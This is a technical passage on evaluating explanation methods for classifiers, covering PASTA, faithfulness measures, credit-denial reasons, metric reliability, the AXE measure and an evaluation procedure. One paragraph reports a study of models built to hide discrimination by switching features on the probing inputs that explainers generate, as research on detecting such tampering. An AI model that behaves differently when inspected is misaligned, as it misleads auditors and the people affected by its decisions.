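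PASTA predicts ratings for new explanations. It overlays the heatmap on the image and uses an existing vision-language model to convert the result into a list of numbers. A small network then estimates the rating from these numbers and the predicted label. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested PASTA on images and explanation methods not used in training. The rank correlation between its estimates and the annotators' most common rating was 0.50 for the first question and between 0.20 and 0.25 for the last four. A single annotator reached 0.84 on the first question, but this figure is inflated if the annotator's own rating helped determine the most common one.

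The PASTA paper also compares PASTA with a benchmark that measures how far heatmaps are from imitations of human heatmaps. It describes the two rankings as consistent, but the benchmark ranks RISE above Grad-CAM, while PASTA ranks Grad-CAM (3.15) above RISE (3.11). The rankings match only in placing Guided Backprop last.

PASTA could replace some early surveys about whether heatmaps of everyday objects look reasonable. It can't replace a faithfulness test, because it receives the image, the heatmap and the label but no information about how the classifier works. If two classifiers give a photograph the same label for different reasons, the same heatmap gets the same score for both.

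Kazmierczak and colleagues changed RISE to favor masks with high PASTA scores, which predict human ratings. When they ignored the classifier's response completely, the predicted rating for one image rose from 4.13 to 4.32, but the faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap marked new regions and left out others.

PASTA also can't show whether people understand a classifier or make better decisions, because its training data contain only ratings. To apply it to L2X's film reviews, an evaluator would first need to collect new ratings of selected words. Even then, the score would only predict which selections people like, which is less than the original human test measured.

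### Why the results disagree

A metric and a human test may measure different things. This is probably the main reason for the low correlations in the PASTA data, where the annotators judged plausibility and the metric was meant to measure faithfulness. It explains less in the study by Colin and colleagues, whose participants had to predict the classifier's output. A faithful heatmap may not have helped them because they couldn't work out what it meant.

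Noise is another reason. If the errors in the two measurements are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human result).

Reliability is the correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement, for instance with two separate groups of people. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, the metric's reliability is 0.7, and the average judgement of two people per explanation has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would be only 0.27. With ten people per explanation, the reliability of the human judgements would rise to about 0.68 and the observed correlation to 0.41. The heatmap study with two answers per photograph could therefore have missed a substantial relationship.

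Finally, a model may rely on evidence that people don't use, such as *Posting* in the newsgroup posts. A faithful explanation that fails a labelling test for this reason may be especially helpful when people have to predict the model's output. Grad-CAM's benefit was largest on the husky task, where the classifier relied on backgrounds such as snow.

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the results:

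| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Different targets | Agreement changes when people do a different task with the same explanations, and more participants don't remove the gap |
| Noisy metric | The metric's ranking changes with the replacement value or with retraining, and averaging several versions improves agreement |
| Noisy human study | Two random halves of the participants rank the explainers differently, and more answers per explanation improve agreement |
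| Unfamiliar evidence | The disagreement is concentrated in cases where the model relies on a shortcut, and shrinks once people learn about the shortcut |

Film reviews with a planted word can test what happens when a classifier relies on evidence unfamiliar to people. Suppose the classifier marks some negative reviews as positive only because they contain a made-up word. One explainer selects the made-up word, and another selects the few compliments in the review. The first explainer scores higher on the deletion metric, because deleting the made-up word changes the label and deleting the compliments doesn't. But people who have to name the classifier's label from the selected words will do better with the compliments.

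The evaluator then asks new participants to predict what the classifier will do when the made-up word appears in other negative reviews. If those who saw the first explainer's selections predict better than those who saw the second's, the metric and the labelling test disagreed because the classifier used a word that means nothing to readers. If neither group beats participants who saw no explanations, the evaluator should check whether the answers are reliable and whether people noticed the word before concluding that the metric is at fault.

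## Choosing among measures that disagree, and reporting the result

Automatic measures also disagree with one another. Scoring the same explanations by infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness may give a different highest-ranked explanation each time, even if every calculation is correct.

### One model, three winners

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, proves this for every pair of the three measures. Each proof needs only one model, one input and two explanations that the two measures rank in opposite orders. The same small model works for all three pairs.

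In a text version of their example, a classifier scores a review by which of four words it contains, and the full review scores 20. Deleting word 1 lowers the score by 12, word 2 by 3, word 3 by 2 and word 4 by 1. Words 1 and 2 alone score 1, words 2 and 3 score 7, words 3 and 4 score 6, and words 1 and 4 score 5. Adding a word never lowers the score, so the model isn't especially strange, and dividing the scores by 20 gives valid probabilities.

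Three explanations assign importance scores to the words, and the top two words form the selection:

| Importance of words 1 to 4 | Selection | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is measured here by deleting one word at a time, so the explanation that lists the fall in score from each of the four deletions is perfect. Words 2 and 3 are the best selection by sufficiency, because that pair scores highest when kept alone. Words 3 and 4 are the best by comprehensiveness, because deleting them leaves words 1 and 2, which score only 1. Both selections omit word 1, although deleting it lowers the score more than deleting any other single word.

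If the evaluator averages the ranks, the winner still depends on which measures are included, but this is harder to see. The second explanation has the best average, but it ties with the third if the evaluator drops infidelity.

Such conflicts do occur with real explainers, though a constructed example can't show how often. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) describes one for a short review that praises "a cop story". Of four explainers, word omission ranked first on sufficiency and LIME ranked last. The two swapped places on the switching point, which measures how soon deletions change the label.

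### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues trace the disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight measures in this form, including these five:

| Measure | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Selected words only | Score stays high | One comparison |
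| Comprehensiveness | Selected words deleted | Score falls | One comparison |
| Deletion curve | Top 1, 2, 3 … features altered | Score falls | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes | Change matches the one predicted | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Larger falls for groups with higher total importance | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve differ only in the altered inputs they use. Post-hoc accuracy, which the scheme doesn't include, differs from sufficiency only in what counts as a good response. The scheme doesn't cover ROAR either, because retraining changes the model as well as the input.

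The measures in the four-word example disagree because they test different claims. Each measure is exact, so the disagreement is not measurement error and more data would not reduce it. The evaluator therefore has to justify a claim before choosing a measure.

### Which reasons belong in a credit denial?

US lenders who turn down an application must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to pick these reasons. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the log-odds of default among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

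Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranking is equivalent to a faithfulness correlation. In the altered applications, groups of factors take their values from the reference profile. A notice scores well if the groups whose replacement lowers the log-odds most also contain more of the factors it names.

The reference profile is the easier choice to justify. The bank's illustration uses a favorable applicant, at the 75th percentile on every variable. Shanklin and colleagues favor an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain where this application fell short. One of the official examples also uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

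The main reason an explanation gives can depend on which applicant is used as the reference. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.04 for each percentage point of available credit in use and by 0.5 for each late payment, and an applicant uses 60% of their credit and has three late payments. Compared with a barely approved applicant who uses 50% and has one late payment, credit use adds 0.4 to the log-odds and late payments add 1.0, so late payments are the main reason. Compared with a very strong applicant who uses 10% and has no late payments, credit use adds 2.0 and late payments add 1.5, so credit use is the main reason.

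Factors that act together are harder to rank. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when both are present. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally between history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

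Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, calculated for the same example, disagree about which notice is better:

| Reasons named | Fall if the applicant corrects only these (comprehensiveness) | Fall if the applicant corrects only the others (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Delinquency and credit use | 7.0 | 6.5 |

The first notice is better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. If the purpose is to help applicants find errors or improve their chances, the second notice is preferable. An applicant whose credit use was misreported would have no reason to check it after reading the first.

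But judging each factor by the effect of correcting it alone isn't a safe general rule either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, as do the regulations.

### Testing the measures themselves

A measure should be valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to, and reliable, meaning its results are consistent. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that a true test of validity would require explanations known to be correct, so they tested reliability. They used one network, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, four explainers and an edge filter that ignores the network.

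One test treats each image as a judge that ranks the explainers. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the judges agree:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

A value of 1 means the same ranking for every image, and 0 means random rankings. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. The edge filter ranked more consistently than the real explainers, and without it the value fell to 0.37. With random colors in place of the mean color, the same deletion test scored only 0.13.

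Low agreement between images doesn't prove that a measure is bad, because one explainer may really be better on frogs and another on trucks. But it does make an average over many images a weak guide to which explainer to trust on the next one. The averages had such narrow margins of error that they could easily give false confidence.

A second, more worrying result is that removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first put the explainers in opposite orders, although both should reward accurate rankings. The edge filter did best when the least important pixels were removed first. It gives low scores to flat areas of color, and painting over these removes little information. Replacing all the pixels along an edge with the mean color, however, changes the contrast but leaves the edge visible. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from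 one model and advise evaluators to run the same checks on their own models. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later applied similar checks.

Chan and colleagues tested measures against a weak form of known answer. They assumed that an explanation from an established method is more faithful than random importance scores, and counted how often each measure agreed. For each model and dataset, they used 8,000 pairs of explanations. The table shows averages over three text datasets:

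| Measure | Agreement, BERT | Agreement, convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation as words are added back | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with single-word deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Switching point | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

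The measure in the last row is nearly useless, but it isn't misleading. Its figure is far below 50% because most of its failures are ties, since deleting one word rarely changes the label. If random scores win no more often than real explanations do, giving half credit for ties would put the figure for BERT between 50% and 54%.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have high agreement and need little computation. An agreement rate of 76% is too low for judging a single explanation, but it is more useful for comparing methods, because a majority over 100 independent texts would almost always be right.

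But telling a real explainer from random scores is easy, and passing that test doesn't show that a measure can rank LIME against L2X. The test also favors measures that resemble the explainers. For example, comprehensiveness relies on deleting words, as the word omission explainer does. Chan and colleagues suggest using transparent models such as linear regression, which would replace the assumption with a known answer. More recent tests are less encouraging. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), on language models' written reasoning, cites findings that prominent faithfulness measures often fail to beat random baselines.

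*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, Kernel SHAP and Feature Ablation on 32 datasets and shows how much it can matter when a measure resembles the method it scores. Feature Ablation replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in the model's output. Faithfulness Estimate, one of the paper's measures, also alters features and correlates the change in output with the importance scores.

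Pereira and colleagues took the cases that all the models got right and grouped the results by model performance. Feature Ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94 on Faithfulness Estimate, Kernel SHAP between 0.28 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.08 and 0.28. On Selectivity, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods were never more than 0.04 apart. They attribute Feature Ablation's high scores on Faithfulness Estimate to the logic it shares with that measure, and suspect that LIME's neighborhood setting lowered its scores.

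LIME and Kernel SHAP reversed order on stability, because LIME's explanations changed much less than Kernel SHAP's when the input changed slightly. Stability alone is weak evidence that a method is good, since a method that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

### AXE and the objection to known answers

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject both comparison with ideal explanations and tests that alter the input. Their three requirements are that a measure should let the best explanation differ between inputs, let it differ between models, and not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

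They object to using a linear model's coefficients as the ground-truth explanation for every input, which is common practice. Suppose a model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3. An explanation that gives both features positive scores and ranks the first higher gets full marks on the usual measures of agreement. It would also get full marks if the coefficients were 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature then hardly matters.

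Their alternative, AXE, works on tables:

1. Take the n most important features according to the explanation.
2. Find the k instances in the dataset with the most similar values on those features.
3. Predict the model's output from its outputs on these neighbors.
4. Count how often the prediction is right.

Suppose a model predicts diabetes for a patient and the explanation names glucose. If the model also predicts diabetes for four of the five patients with the closest glucose levels, AXE counts the explanation as a success. If the explanation named age and the model predicted diabetes for only two of the five patients closest in age, it would count as a failure. An evaluator should leave the patient being explained out of the dataset, a step the published algorithm doesn't mention. Otherwise, with one neighbor (k = 1), the patient is usually their own nearest neighbor, and almost any explanation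 succeeds.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) tested AXE on models built to hide discrimination. The models used race or gender on real data, but switched to a harmless feature on the unrealistic inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. In all ten tests, AXE scored the explanation that named race or gender higher than the false explanations. A measure that alters the important features failed in three of the tests, and one that alters the unimportant features failed in seven.

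This is good evidence against relying on altered inputs when someone may have tampered with the model. It is also a ground-truth test, because Rawal and colleagues knew which feature each model used and could not have counted the failures otherwise.

Their objection is strongest against a single set of coefficients applied to every input. A better ground truth can vary from one input to the next. For example, suppose a linear model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, the first feature is at its average, and the second is two units above its average. Their contributions relative to an average input are 0 and 0.6, so the second feature explains this instance. In Syn4, the relevant features also change between instances. When k = 1, the same feature can reasonably be the right answer for two different linear models.

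AXE also has weaknesses that show up when the correct answer is known. If a table contains the same measurement in two columns, AXE scores both equally, even if the model uses only one. In the three-coin example, the deciding coin predicts the label 90% of the time with or without the switch, so AXE wouldn't penalize an explanation that leaves out the switch.

A selector that knows the model's output can exploit AXE too. Suppose a table has ten columns of pure noise, and for each column the neighbors vote for the model's output half the time. If the votes are independent, then for 99.9% of instances (1 − 0.5¹⁰) the selector can find at least one noise column whose neighbors vote for that output. AXE is a useful addition for tables when altered inputs are a concern, but an evaluator should first check it on data with known answers.

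### A procedure for the whole evaluation

The evaluator should begin with a claim that could turn out to be false. "These words explain the review" is too vague to test. Each of the following claims has a measure that could refute it:

| Claim | Measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The words are enough to produce the model's label | Post-hoc accuracy, sufficiency | No better than random words |
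| The output depends on the words | Comprehensiveness | Deleting them matters no more than deleting random words |
| The selection contains the features behind the label | TPR and FDR on synthetic data | No better than chance or the best single list |
| The choice of words carries no hidden information | EVAL-X, ENCODE-METER | ENCODE-METER clearly above its value for a fixed selection |
| The words help people predict the model | Counterfactual simulation | No gain over a placebo |

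The rest of the procedure makes the comparison fair and shows how certain the result is.

1. Match k across methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that tests that alter the input can unfairly penalize methods that lose different amounts of information. For text, count positions, because LIME lists a repeated word once and L2X can select it several times. If a method chooses its own k, compare it with others at its average k and report the whole curve.

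2. Add selectors that should fail. For film reviews, these are ten random words, the first ten words of every review, and the word-counting selector that knows only the classifier's label. The second is a constant selector, so it can't adapt to the review or encode the label. For images, use random regions and an edge filter.

3. Repeat the training with different random seeds. Suppose five runs of L2X give post-hoc accuracies of 90.1%, 91.4%, 89.2%, 90.8% and 91.0%. The mean is 90.5% and the 95% margin of error is 1.1 points. A single run on 25,000 reviews would suggest a margin of only 0.4, because it ignores the variation between runs. If the claim is about a method in general, vary the classifier as well.

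4. Compare methods on the same inputs. Suppose that on 1,000 reviews, method A preserves the label in 910 and method B in 890. If only A succeeds on 40 reviews and only B on 20, the difference is 2 points with a margin of 1.5. Treating the two results as if they came from separate reviews would give a margin of 2.6, and the difference would no longer be significant. For scores such as comprehensiveness, draw reviews at random with replacement thousands of times, keep each review's scores for both methods together, and see how much the difference varies.

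5. Choose one main measure. Five explainers make ten pairs, and four measures make 40 comparisons. If the explainers were all equally good, about two comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level. Either correct for this or label the other results as exploratory.

6. Write down every setting before seeing the scores. This includes the replacement value, k, the tuning budget for each method, and whether the target is the model's label or the true one. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) shows that switching between two common ways of altering pixels can completely change which explainer wins on MNIST. Three acceptable options for each of five settings allow 243 different evaluations, and an evaluator who tries many of them can probably find one that favors a preferred method. If there is no good reason to prefer one option, run several and report how often each method wins.

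The report should include the measures on which the preferred method did worse than another method. In their ten-item checklist, Sarpong and Commey treat no single measure as authoritative and recommend reporting disagreements between measures. The checklist also covers the assumptions behind the explanations, such as the reference input.

Existing software can do some of the calculations. Quantus has 27 measures, according to Pereira and colleagues, and accepts any explanation expressed as importance scores. A mask of ones and zeros works, but correlation measures will treat all ten selected words as equally important. Some of the measures require images, so Pereira and colleagues had to reshape table rows to use one of them. OpenXAI can compare explanations with a linear model's coefficients or measure how the output changes when features are altered.

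Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) point out in *EvalxNLP* that neither has measures designed for text. Their toolkit adds some, such as agreement with the words people marked. On film reviews, DeepLIFT scored best overall for faithfulness, SHAP for plausibility and Integrated Gradients for simplicity, so the best explainer depends on the property being measured.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups. Evaluators can use it for a wider search, looking up measures by the type of explanation and the quality they test. Choosing measures from different groups also reduces the risk of counting nearly the same evidence twice.

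### Reading the pattern of results

A combination of scores often says more than any one of them. These patterns are starting points for finding the cause, and L2X's single-pixel selections on MNIST are an example of the first:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy with the selector's own predictor, low EVAL-X accuracy | Encoding, or selections much smaller than the evaluator's training masks | Retrain the evaluator on masks of the right size, then estimate ENCODE-METER |
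| High TPR except for the switch feature | The choice of the other features reveals the switch | Increase k, or train the predictor on random masks |
| Good sufficiency, poor comprehensiveness | The input contains redundant evidence | Delete the selection, run the selector again and delete the second selection too |
| Good comprehensiveness, poor sufficiency | The selected words need their context, or the model reacts badly to masking | Keep neighboring words, then test a copy trained on random masks |
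| High post-hoc accuracy, TPR near chance | The model uses features outside the rule | Change one feature at a time and record the model's output |
| Own predictor and TPR both near chance | The selector is undertrained | Train until the loss on held-out data stops falling |
| Random words score almost as well as every method | k is too large, or one label dominates | Reduce k and find the score for a blank input |
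| The winner changes with the replacement value | The model reacts to unfamiliar inputs | Use more realistic replacements |
| Similar scores but different selections across seeds | Several selections work equally well | Look for duplicate or strongly correlated features |

If the checks find no fault and the measures still disagree, the evaluator should report what each measure supports, because a single combined score would hide the difference. For example, if keeping only the ten selected words preserves the label in 90% of reviews but deleting them changes it in only 15%, the words are usually enough to produce the label but rarely necessary for it.
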